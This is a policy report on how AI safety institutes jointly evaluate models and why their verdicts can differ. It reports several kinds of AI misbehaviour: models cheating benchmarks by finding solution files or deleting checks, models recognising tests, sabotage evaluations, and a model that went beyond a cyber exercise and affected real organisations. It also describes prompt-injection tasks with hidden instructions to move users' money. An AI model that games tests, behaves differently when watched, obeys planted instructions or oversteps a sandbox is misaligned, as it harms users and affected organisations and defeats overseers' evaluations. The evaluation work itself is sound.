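On the maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower than the US score. The teams shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on answer length. A model can solve a problem correctly and still be marked wrong because the software misses the answer or the length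 limit cuts it off.

The reading scores differed because the institutes had deliberately written different prompts, not because anyone had made a mistake. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions. The Americans told the model in detail how to answer, had it reason first, and spent extra time improving the prompt. A regulator might reasonably want either the American score, which shows roughly what the model could do with careful instructions, or the British score, which shows what it did with plain ones.

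The US institute also ran a general knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were in English for every language, which may have lowered the model's scores in the others. After discussing this, the members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests.

The American and British institutes also tested an Anthropic model together in 2024, before its release. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) describes this test and the pilot as the first real signs of collaboration between the institutes. Hersey also asked whether the collaboration would last, since the UK seemed to be moving away from forcing developers to submit models and the American institute's future was uncertain.

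### February 2025: the same questions in ten languages

The next exercise had a language part, led by Singapore and Japan, and a cybersecurity part, led by the UK. For the language part, members prepared up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Swahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran them on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

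Another language model then judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgements. Automated judges are attractive because they can read thousands of answers in an afternoon. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that the judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In English, Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili the rate was 5% or less. A shortage of training data can't fully explain the disagreement, because Japanese had the highest rate and there is plenty of Japanese text to train a model on.

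The judge and the human reviewer disagreed most often because a model gave a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked whether they could use it for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because so much detail seemed to encourage the test.

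The correct verdict sometimes depended on the country. The Canadian institute reviewed the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. A model that helped would have failed the test for doing something legal there.

Vij and colleagues' results come from a single run in each language, and most languages had few reviewers. Some reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. But repeated runs in English, Japanese and Mandarin gave consistent overall results.

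In the cybersecurity part, the UK tested Mistral Large on 40 hacking tasks and more than 130,000 other prompts. France supplied one of the two benchmarks, and Japan and South Korea translated the material. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the members had learned from the pilot and agreed on all the prompts beforehand, which saved them a good deal of time afterwards. But because one institute ran the tests with one agreed set-up, the members could not see how much their results would have differed if they had worked separately.

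### July 2025: agents that hack

The largest exercise tested agents, which are models that plan, use software tools and carry out a task over many steps. For the cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models, labelled E and F in the report, on Cybench, which has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode, which has 79 mostly easier ones. In both benchmarks, an agent has to find a hidden piece of text by getting past a computer's defences. The exercise used the American institute's version of Cybench, although the institute did not take part.

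The institutes first agreed on a basic set-up, with ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They then changed one setting at a time to see how much it mattered. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report these effects:

| What the institutes changed | Effect on the success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Benchmark | By far the largest: Model E solved about 68% on Intercode and 11% on Cybench, Model F about 57% and 8% |
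| Temperature (how random the model's choice of words is) | Higher settings hurt one model and not the other |
| Token limit, doubled to 5 million | Almost none |
| Wording of the agent's instructions | Not significant |
| Removal of one software tool | Not significant, as the agents mostly found a way round |

Two laboratories could therefore describe Model E as a competent hacker or a poor one, depending only on which benchmark they had picked.

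In the report's detailed results, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperature settings. But the report's key findings and the official summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, name Model F as the model affected. The detailed results are more convincing because they include the figures, so a foreign regulator who had read only the summary would have lowered the temperature for the wrong model.

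Seah and colleagues suggest that Model F seemed steadier because it ran with two additional settings that stopped it from choosing unlikely words, whatever the temperature. Model E had no such limits, so even the detailed finding may reflect the settings rather than the models themselves.

Repeating each task was important because a score based on one attempt per task would have depended partly on luck. On 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks (49%), Model E succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. The same was true of Model F on 45 tasks (57%). About five attempts per task removed most of the uncertainty that repetition could remove, and going on to ten added little.

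The two agents also failed in different ways. On Cybench, Model E used up its tokens in 81% of its failed attempts, often by repeating a plan that had already failed. Model F ran out in only 19%, because it tended to give up early. Doubling the token limit barely helped, though an evaluator who saw how often Model E ran out would probably raise it.

Some failures were the testers' fault. A keyword search found signs of a technical problem, such as a missing file or a failed connection, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Better agents would probably have worked around most of these problems. Still, the low scores on this hacking test are less reassuring because errors like the wrong filename account for part of them.

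Three institutes ran these tests, but Seah and colleagues' statistical model does not show whether they got the same results from the same set-up, because it has no term for the institute. It estimates the effects of the benchmark, the AI model and the various settings.

### July 2025: agents that leak data or commit fraud

Singapore led the other part, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and banking. The agents were Model A, a large closed model, and Model B, a smaller open one. The tasks came in three types:

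- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent should refuse.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or website contains a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent should ignore the instruction.
- The request is vague or riskier than the user realises, such as posting a batch of messages when one contains a password. The agent should ask, or leave the password out.

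Model A passed about 46% of the tasks on average and Model B about 23%. These figures reflect both safety and skill, because an agent also failed if it could not complete a harmless task. Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian reviewers concluded that this was mostly because the agents often could not use the tools well enough to carry out the instructions, and they expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their skills improved.

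Passing a test in one language was weak evidence that an agent would pass it in another. Kenya contributed a task in which the agent was told to pose as a phone company's customer service and send a customer a fake link for changing a PIN. Both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu. South Korea compared 239 English results with the Korean results for the same tasks. Of the 112 passes in English, 50 were failures in Korean, while only nine of the 127 failures in English were passes in Korean.

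Two further models, C and D, acted as automated judges, and human reviewers assessed the same records. This time the judges did not have to decide whether a single answer was acceptable. They had to follow everything an agent had done, and they did it worse. By UK AISI's figures, Model C disagreed with the humans in about 23% of cases on average and Model D in about 28%. The national teams' figures by language were:

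| Language | Model C disagreed with humans | Model D disagreed with humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 12% on fraud, 20% on leaks | 16% on fraud, 34% on leaks |
| French | 10% on fraud, 20% on leaks | 14% on fraud, 34% on leaks |
| Korean | 9% on fraud, 25% on leaks | 16% on fraud, 28% on leaks |
| Farsi | 22% overall | 27% overall |
| Hindi | 27% on fraud, 25% on leaks | 44% on fraud, 52% on leaks |
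| Kiswahili | 30% on fraud, 45% on leaks | 38% on fraud, 45% on leaks |
| Telugu | 35–40% overall | 35–40% overall |
| Mandarin | 34% on fraud, 52% on leaks | 45% on fraud, 65% on leaks |

Japan did not give a single rate, but the gap in its results could be large. On leak tasks with a hidden instruction, human reviewers passed one agent 76% of the time in Japanese, while an automated judge passed it 28% of the time.

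The rows are only roughly comparable. In the main report, the overall rates run from 15% to 36% for Model C and from 23% to 41% for Model D, and the Mandarin figures are well above those ranges. The main report leaves out cases that the human reviewers could not assess. The Australian team, which handled Mandarin, attributes its high rates partly to such cases, so it probably counted them. The teams apparently did not all calculate the rates the same way, even though they had shared guides.

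The judges were usually more lenient than the humans. Some agents started on a harmful request and then paused to ask the user a question. The humans failed these agents for starting, while some judges passed them because they hadn't finished. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the humans, so an institute can't correct a foreign judge's scores by subtracting a few points.

The human reviewers did not always agree with each other either. The Japanese and Australian teams both report Model B's results on the 25 vague or risky tasks in English, apparently from the same run. The Japanese team reports a pass rate of 28% (seven tasks) and the Australian team 12% (three tasks). Their figures are close on most other English tasks. Seah and colleagues mention that some reviewers forced a pass or a fail on doubtful cases while others marked them as impossible to assess, which may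 explain part of the gap.

### Who ran the models

These were joint exercises, but most members did not run the main tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, went through the published reports and recorded what each institute did in each exercise. Their 29 records add up as follows:

| Member | Exercises it led or co-led | Exercises in which it is known to have run models |
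| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 |
| UK | 3 | 3 |
| US | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 |

The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's role grew between February and July 2025, from checking answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new tasks on fraud, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises, though the reports may have left it out.

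Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation does not give an institute the power to carry one out. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work. They also note that the automated judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member, and Kenya had little control over the judges, so the people best placed to notice the errors had the least say over the judges. They do not claim that this caused the errors.

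Dividing the work seems sensible if the goal is to produce one good joint report. Ten institutes do not need to pay for computing power to run the same test ten times, and a native speaker of Kiswahili may add more by reading answers than by running the test. Canada, a rich country, had a role much like Kenya's, so poverty does not explain the division, and both countries may have chosen their roles.

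The objection is weaker when applied to mutual recognition. A country that has never run a test has no practical way to check a foreign result, and other countries have no track record by which to judge any results it produces.

Canada and Kenya could both close that gap by repeating part of a published exercise, since most of the models and tasks are public. The Network seems to have stopped joint testing for now. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after the July 2025 one, although UK AISI reports that the members' next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

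### A shared protocol and a shared verdict

The exercises show that institutes on several continents can run a shared protocol. They can agree on tasks, prompts and numbers of attempts, divide up the testing and analysis, and find each other's mistakes. In November 2024 the teams had to debug together to bring their maths scores into line. Eight months later, in July 2025, they had progressed enough to start from a common set-up and study the effects of changing it.

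The institutes did not design the exercises to show that one institute's verdict can replace another's. In February 2025 the Network said that nobody should read the results as a sign that a system was safe or fit for release. A model could pass or fail each of the July tasks, but there was no overall mark it had to reach. One institute ran most of the language and fraud tests, so there was usually no second verdict to compare with the first.

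To test directly whether one institute's evaluation could replace another's, two institutes would test the same model separately against a pass mark fixed beforehand, then compare their verdicts before discussing them. The pilot came closest to this, although it had no pass mark. If the institutes had required 93% on the maths problems, Singapore would at first have failed a model that the UK and the US passed, and the joint debugging would have removed the disagreement. If they had required an F1 score of 80 on the reading test, only the US would have passed the model. Debugging would not have resolved that disagreement, because the institutes would first have had to agree on how hard an evaluator should try to get a good answer.

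## Why two laboratories can reach different verdicts on one model

A law might require extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 20% of a certain kind of hacking task. A laboratory in London could put a model below that line while a laboratory in Singapore puts it above. The difference may be due to chance, or the laboratories may have run the test differently, as the institutes did with the reading questions in the pilot exercise. Their tests may also measure different abilities, only one of which the law covers. Running more tasks helps only if the difference is due to chance.

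### Chance

Say the model would solve 18% of all tasks of this kind, so it belongs below the line. Each laboratory draws its own 100 independent tasks, gives the model one attempt at each and counts the successes. The probability that a laboratory counts 20 or more is

q = Σ C(100, k) × 0.18^k × 0.82^(100−k), summed from k = 20 to k = 100, ≈ 0.34

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k tasks out of 100. Each laboratory therefore has about one chance in three of putting the model on the wrong side. They disagree when exactly one of them does so:

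P(disagree) = 2q(1 − q) = 2 × 0.34 × 0.66 ≈ 0.45

Two competent laboratories with identical methods would disagree almost half the time. If each used 1,000 tasks, with the line at 200, q would fall to about 0.056 and they would disagree a little over 10% of the time.

The laboratories disagree this often only because the model's true rate is so close to the threshold. If that rate were 10%, two laboratories running 100 tasks each would disagree less than 1% of the time.

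The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. If ten of them depend on the same trick, the model will tend to solve all ten or none, so the 100 tasks provide less information than 100 independent tasks would.

The laboratories could agree more often by using the same 100 tasks, but their agreement would then be weaker evidence. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises a 2026 publication by the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. In NIST's data, some pairs of models clearly differed on the fixed set, but the evidence did not show a difference on similar questions in general. A law on hacking is about a model's general ability, and if the shared set happens to contain too many easy tasks, both laboratories will misjudge that ability in the same direction.

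Repeating each task averages out a model's inconsistency on a given question, but not the effect of which questions the laboratory happened to draw. NIST found that a group of models scored roughly 83% on each of two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about logical arguments. On the tables, the models were more consistent on each question, but their scores varied more from one question to the next. Extra questions would therefore help an evaluator more on the tables, while extra attempts at each question would help more on the logical arguments.

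A laboratory can show how much luck may have affected its score by reporting a confidence interval. If it repeated the test many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the model's true success rate. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89%. For a model that solves 18 of 100 hacking tasks, the usual formula (Wilson's) gives an interval of 12% to 27%. If a threshold falls within that interval, the laboratory cannot tell which side of it the model is on and should report that.

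A regulator could require the whole interval to lie below 20%. With 100 tasks, a model would then pass only if it solved 12 or fewer, and the two laboratories in the example would disagree about 13% of the time. But they would disagree half the time about a model with a true rate of 12.5%. The stricter rule may be worth having because it makes a lucky pass less likely, but the verdict would still depend on chance for models within some range of true rates, and only more tasks would narrow that range.

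### Method

Now let the Singapore laboratory be better at capability elicitation, the work of bringing out what a model can do. With its clearer prompts and better tools, the model's true rate is 24%, while in London it is still 18%. If q₁ and q₂ are the two laboratories' probabilities of counting 20% or more, then

P(disagree) = q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁)

With 1,000 tasks each, q₁ is about 0.056 and q₂ about 0.999, so the laboratories disagree about 94% of the time.

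| Tasks per laboratory | Disagreement with the same method (18% and 18%) | Disagreement with different elicitation (18% and 24%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 45% | 61% |
| 1,000 | About 10% | 94% |
| 10,000 | Almost never | Almost always |

More data removes disagreement caused by chance, but not disagreement caused by different test conditions. With 10,000 tasks, the London laboratory would typically report an interval of 17% to 19% and the Singapore laboratory one of 23% to 25%, and both would be right about the conditions they tested. A confidence interval accounts only for chance, so a foreign regulator who treats it as the full uncertainty will be too confident.

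A regulator could have good reasons to want either figure, as with the pilot's reading scores. For dangerous abilities, a regulator with both reports should usually rely on the higher score, because it is easier for a laboratory to miss an ability than to produce one that isn't there, as long as it has ruled out cheating and has not fitted its prompts to the tasks it reports on. Even the higher score may be too low if a third laboratory could get a better result from the model.

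### Settings that change the score

*Best Practice*, the guidance that members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026, covers most of the choices that could lead laboratories in London and Singapore to different verdicts on the same model.

Differences in prompts are the most obvious reason for different verdicts. A model can lose points for correct work if the instructions are unclear, and it may refuse a task if the prompt sounds like a crime. Evaluators therefore adjust their prompts over several rounds. If they do this on the tasks that produce the final score, the prompts will fit those tasks and the score will overstate the model's ability. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five tasks for a first look, 70–80% of the tasks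 for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result.

This split is sensible, but it leaves at most 30 of 100 tasks for the final score. With 30 tasks and the line at six, two laboratories testing the 18% model with identical methods would disagree about half the time. The Network adds that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tasks matters more, so the remedy is a larger set of tasks.

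The tools a model is given can affect its test results. With a network scanner, it may solve tasks that it could not solve with only a command line. Internet access is the hardest case because a model may use it to look up the published solution. Blocking access prevents this but makes the test less like a real attack.

The budget for each task includes the tokens the model may use, how much it reasons before answering, and the number of attempts. London may give the model one attempt, while Singapore counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, a measure called pass@10. If the model has an 18% chance on every attempt at every task, Singapore's score will be 1 − 0.82^10, or about 86%. If it always solves the same 18 tasks out of 100 and only those, Singapore's score will be 18%, the same as London's. Real models fall between these extremes, so converting one laboratory's score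 into the other's requires the results of the individual attempts.

Grading can change a verdict even when the model's output is identical. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research while working as research assistants. An automated grader flagged some runs as sabotage, but when the researchers checked a sample of these by hand, every one was a false alarm. A laboratory that relied on the grader alone would have reported sabotage.

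The test software used by Souly and colleagues could also rewind a conversation and try again, for instance when the model refused. A single run could therefore have several endings, so they had to count each outcome in three ways: in the last ending, in any ending, and as an average over all endings. Another laboratory could legitimately publish just one of these counts. The choice of grader also matters. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) advises against using a grader from the same family as the tested model, because models tend to favour output like their own.

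Language can affect how hard a task is for a model and how likely the model is to refuse it. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the Network's members agree that safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system. In the joint exercises, a pass in English was weak evidence of a pass in Korean, so a laboratory in Seoul and one in London could reach different verdicts and both be right about their own users.

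The two laboratories may not have tested exactly the same model. Developers update models, sometimes with little change to the name, and hosting companies can run the same model differently. A host may store the parameters with less precision to save memory, or limit how much text the model can read at once. Answers can vary even with the randomness setting at zero, for example because of how the host groups requests from different customers.

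The Network recommends catching a faulty copy by comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large gaps. This will find real errors, but a laboratory that looks for mistakes only when it disagrees with the developer will tend to end up with results closer to the developer's, and a foreign regulator presumably wanted an independent figure.

The last setting is whether the model's safeguards are on. A model may refuse most hacking tasks and score 3% with its safeguards on, but score 24% with them off. The lower score is useful for judging a chatbot that only the developer can modify. The higher score is more relevant if thieves might steal the model's parameters, or if anyone can download them and remove the safeguards.

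The guidance does not estimate how much each of these choices matters. The joint exercises measured the effects of a few, but only for two models that are now old. A second country therefore has no formula for correcting a foreign score, so it has to know the settings or repeat part of the test.

### What the score means

London and Singapore could agree on 18% and still mislead the regulator if the test lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability it claims to measure. In many hacking tests, the model has to find a hidden piece of text on a computer, whereas the law in the example is presumably about attacks on companies and hospitals. A model could be good at such puzzles and bad at planning a long intrusion, or the reverse. The test's result also has to hold outside the test. This is called external validity, and the EU's Code of Practice requires it.

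The name of a test is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. NIST studied how 22 models did on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found that the difficulty ratings assigned by the question writers were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different questions are hard for models and people, or the writers' ratings were inaccurate. In both cases, a regulator who reads that a model solved 18% of "expert-level" tasks should not assume that it has 18% of an expert's ability.

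Contamination is another threat to validity. A model may have seen the test questions and answers during training, in which case its score partly reflects memory. If Singapore used published tasks and London used new ones, contamination alone could produce scores of 24% and 18%. Better elicitation in Singapore could produce the same scores. To distinguish the two, Singapore could run London's tasks with its own prompts and tools unchanged. If its score drops, the tasks are at least part of the explanation.

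Evaluators can reduce contamination by keeping some tasks secret. ISED recommends holding back part of every test set and comparing the scores on the public and secret parts. It warns that withholding a small part may not be enough, since developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* describes a voluntary American programme that tests submitted models on data their developers have not seen. NIST has cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the early results, because the programme starts with few datasets and tasks.

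A model can also get a high score by cheating. The Network's examples include finding a solution file left in the test environment and deleting the checks that a program was supposed to pass. A laboratory that reads the logs may discard such a success, while one that looks only at the final score counts it.

### From a model to a product

Builders add instructions, data, filters and tools to a model to make a product, and each addition can make the product safer or more dangerous than the model alone. A filter might block nearly all hacking requests, while a set of security tools might help the model solve twice as many tasks.

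The same flaw can also cause different harms depending on how the model is used. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of a model that makes things up. It may invent a historical fact in general conversation or a refund policy in a customer-service chatbot, and if the chatbot can act on its own, it may pay out the wrong refund. A test of general knowledge would not show how often the chatbot pays out wrong refunds.

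There is no universal pass mark for products, so Singapore AISI proposes two substitutes. Evaluators can list failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, then fix and retest the product until they no longer find any of those failures. They can also compare the product with an earlier version, a similar product or human performance.

The second method is practical, but it could lead to new disagreements between countries. Hiring software with the same rate of unfair rejections in two countries could pass in one because recruiters there make more of them, and fail in the other because recruiters there make fewer. Singapore AISI itself considers comparing results across deployments an unsolved problem and calls for shared reporting standards.

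### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects that it is being tested may hold back or behave more cautiously than usual, which makes its score a poor predictor of its behaviour in use.

In the same study of research assistants, Souly and colleagues recorded how often models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases, and in 36.3% when it could reason before answering. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. Newer models have since overtaken both, but the problem persists.

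The researchers also asked models directly to tell tests from real use. They used records of their own colleagues' work with a coding assistant and a test environment that closely imitated it. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model identified the test only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model they compared was better at identifying the sabotage tests. This may be partly because a request to weaken another model's safety training is suspicious however realistic the surroundings are.

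Sonnet 4.5 judged the original version of the test software to be more test-like than the more realistic version in 74% of comparisons. Two laboratories could therefore give a model the same scenario and get different behaviour because one environment looks fake. However, these comparisons measure recognition, which need not change what a model does. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. The Network advises evaluators to report, alongside the score, any remarks the model makes about being tested, and acknowledges that measuring unspoken recognition is still a research problem.

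### What governments have agreed on

The Network's guidance addresses the difference between London and Singapore by separating scoring from the way evaluators get answers out of a model. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria, instructions and graders, so that evaluators compare the models' answers and not differences in marking. The way they get those answers may have to vary. Everyone should use the same prompt when the aim is to compare how models respond to it, but a test of what a model can do may need a different prompt for each model, because one that suits the first may be useless for the next.

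This is a reasonable division, but it still allows the disagreement between 18% and 24%. Both laboratories could follow the guidance, since it calls for elicitation "at a level relevant to the evaluation objective" without specifying how much effort is enough. They would at least have to document what they tried, so a regulator could see why their scores differ.

The document is only for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. It does not cover how to interpret the results and reach a verdict. It also leaves out red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get past a model's safeguards), tests of how a model tends to behave, and problems specific to agents. Many of its recommendations apply to agents too, but a regulator worried about hacking would need more, because the most realistic hacking tests use agents. The members' plan to work on agents next is therefore sensible.

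Much of the guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that the US centre for AI testing published in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: choosing objectives and tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft therefore goes a step further than the Network's document. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* that the draft recommends quantifying uncertainty and avoiding claims that go beyond what was tested. The draft describes automated tests as most useful for structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time, and less useful where people are involved or the answers are a matter of opinion.

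In comments on the draft, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy is not enough and that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate objective. An agent that does a task correctly nine times out of ten may have an impressive average and still be unfit to run payments. A foreign regulator deciding whether to recognise an evaluation can't tell this from a report that gives only the average.

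NIST has since started to address one of the gaps. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft in November on uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's ability to do something compared with, say, an internet search. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI.) The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. For biological weapons in particular, a good uplift study would be closer to what governments want to know than a score on exam questions.

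Several questions remain open among the Network's members. In February they had not agreed on whether every evaluation needs a risk model, which is an account of how the measured ability could lead to harm, or on how flexible report templates should be. The July guidance adds the question of whether a version of a test that uses less computing power still counts as good practice. If it does not, many smaller countries will be unable to produce results that others accept.

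The French institute has suggested a way to use a small budget. According to UK AISI's summary, evaluators should first establish which decision their work will inform and which results would change it, then start with light tests and test more thoroughly only where they find something. In the hacking example, they would have little reason to run another 950 tasks if a model solved two of the first 50, but good reason if it solved ten.

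### What a test report should contain

A regulator who receives two conflicting reports needs to work out which kind of disagreement she has. ISED's guidance lists the minimum that evaluators should disclose:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it applies to, such as ordinary customers or determined criminals
- the method, including how the evaluator scored the answers and how far people checked automated scores
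- the exact model or system and its settings
- the limits of the result, including its statistical uncertainty
- any conflict of interest, such as payment by the developer

Carro and colleagues give a more detailed list for the third item. A report should identify the model by name and version and state whether anyone has tuned it further. It should also describe how the evaluator accessed the model, which tools were available, and any limits on tokens or queries.

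With this information, the regulator can first compare the confidence intervals. If both include 20%, chance alone may explain the different verdicts, and the laboratories should run more tasks. If the intervals are far apart, she can compare the prompts, tools, budgets and versions, and ask one laboratory to rerun a sample with the other's set-up. If the numbers agree but the conclusions differ, more testing is unlikely to help, and the two sides will have to discuss what the law is meant to prevent.

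A report can also disclose too much. ISED advises evaluators to withhold material that would help someone build a weapon or bypass a model's safeguards, and to withhold enough of the test questions to prevent contamination. They should then describe how they built and checked the test, possibly with harmless sample questions. ISED proposes different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer, who may need to know exactly which attacks worked. A foreign regulator can therefore check a disputed result properly only if the laboratory treats the regulator as a trusted body.

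## Secrecy, model access and political trust

A laboratory that trusts a foreign regulator may still be unable to give it the full results of a safety test, because the developer or the laboratory's own government objects. The laboratory may not even get access to the most capable models. This happened to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to hold back their new models.

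### What the receiving authority needs to see

An authority that relies on a foreign result needs the tasks, the settings, the exact version of the model and full transcripts of what the model wrote and did. A UK AISI test of Claude Mythos 5 shows why a score is not enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and did things that affected real people and organisations.

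A foreign authority that saw only how often the model retrieved the data would not learn about those nine runs, but it could find them in the transcripts. It would also need to know the test settings, because the model could hardly have reached real organisations without internet access. UK AISI no longer enables internet access by default, so a later test might not show this behaviour even if the model had not improved.

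### Why it may not get it

Developers have good reasons to keep transcripts secret. A transcript can reveal how a model reasons and which instructions its developer gave it, and a competitor could use thousands of transcripts to train its own model. Access to the model itself is even more sensitive. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. Testers can often use a model remotely without holding a copy of it, but they still end up with the transcripts.

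Article 78 of the AI Act requires EU authorities and notified bodies to protect trade secrets. It also lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if the two sides have an arrangement that protects it adequately. Under such an arrangement, the Commission could legally send a developer's file to a Canadian regulator. Whether a file could be sent from Canada to the EU depends on Canadian law and on any contract between the tester and the developer.

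Where testing is voluntary, the developer can negotiate its contract with the tester. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), for instance, reports that the US government's testing centre has renegotiated some of its agreements with developers. A contract could forbid the tester to show its report to another government. The best time to agree on whether the report can be shared is before the test, because a developer whose model has just done badly has a strong reason to refuse.

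Governments may also classify what they find. If a model finds a flaw in software that power stations use, an attacker could use the transcript to break in, and a transcript from a biological test might help someone make a pathogen. The foreign authority may then receive a conclusion, such as "this model gives substantial help to an attacker", without the evidence for it. Allies can share more through intelligence channels, but the regulator's staff need security clearance to read it. An authority that restricts a model because of secret evidence may also struggle to defend the decision in court.

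Private test questions create a similar conflict. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data, but it prevents a foreign regulator from judging whether they are good. The regulator's experts could read the questions on the laboratory's premises without taking copies. The regulator could also send the laboratory a few secret questions of its own and check whether the model does about as well on them. Both methods require some trust, though much less than accepting the score without any check.

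### The American request of September 2026

The US government had restricted access to American models before the dispute with Britain. In June, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a directive from the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The White House then asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that OpenAI agreed, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model".

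*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 9 September that UK AISI had not received Anthropic's newest model. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them.

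The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico report summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the government made the request because it wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and because the developers were American companies. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model".

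Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that neither company had replied to the trade publication ITPro when it published its story. Anthropic's launch announcement for Mythos 5.1 did say that the company was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access.

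On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Developers could again give UK AISI unreleased models. The table separates what people involved have confirmed from what rests on press reports.

| Claim | Who reported it | Confirmation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The White House asked for the delay | Politico, citing a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official | A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
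| UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | Several outlets from 9 September | The institute's director acknowledged it |
| Anthropic held the model back because of the request | Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed | None from Anthropic |
| The White House reversed the decision | The Telegraph | None at first from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic |

The last entry relies on a Reuters story published in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), published a month later, treats the reversal as fact, but both cite the Telegraph.

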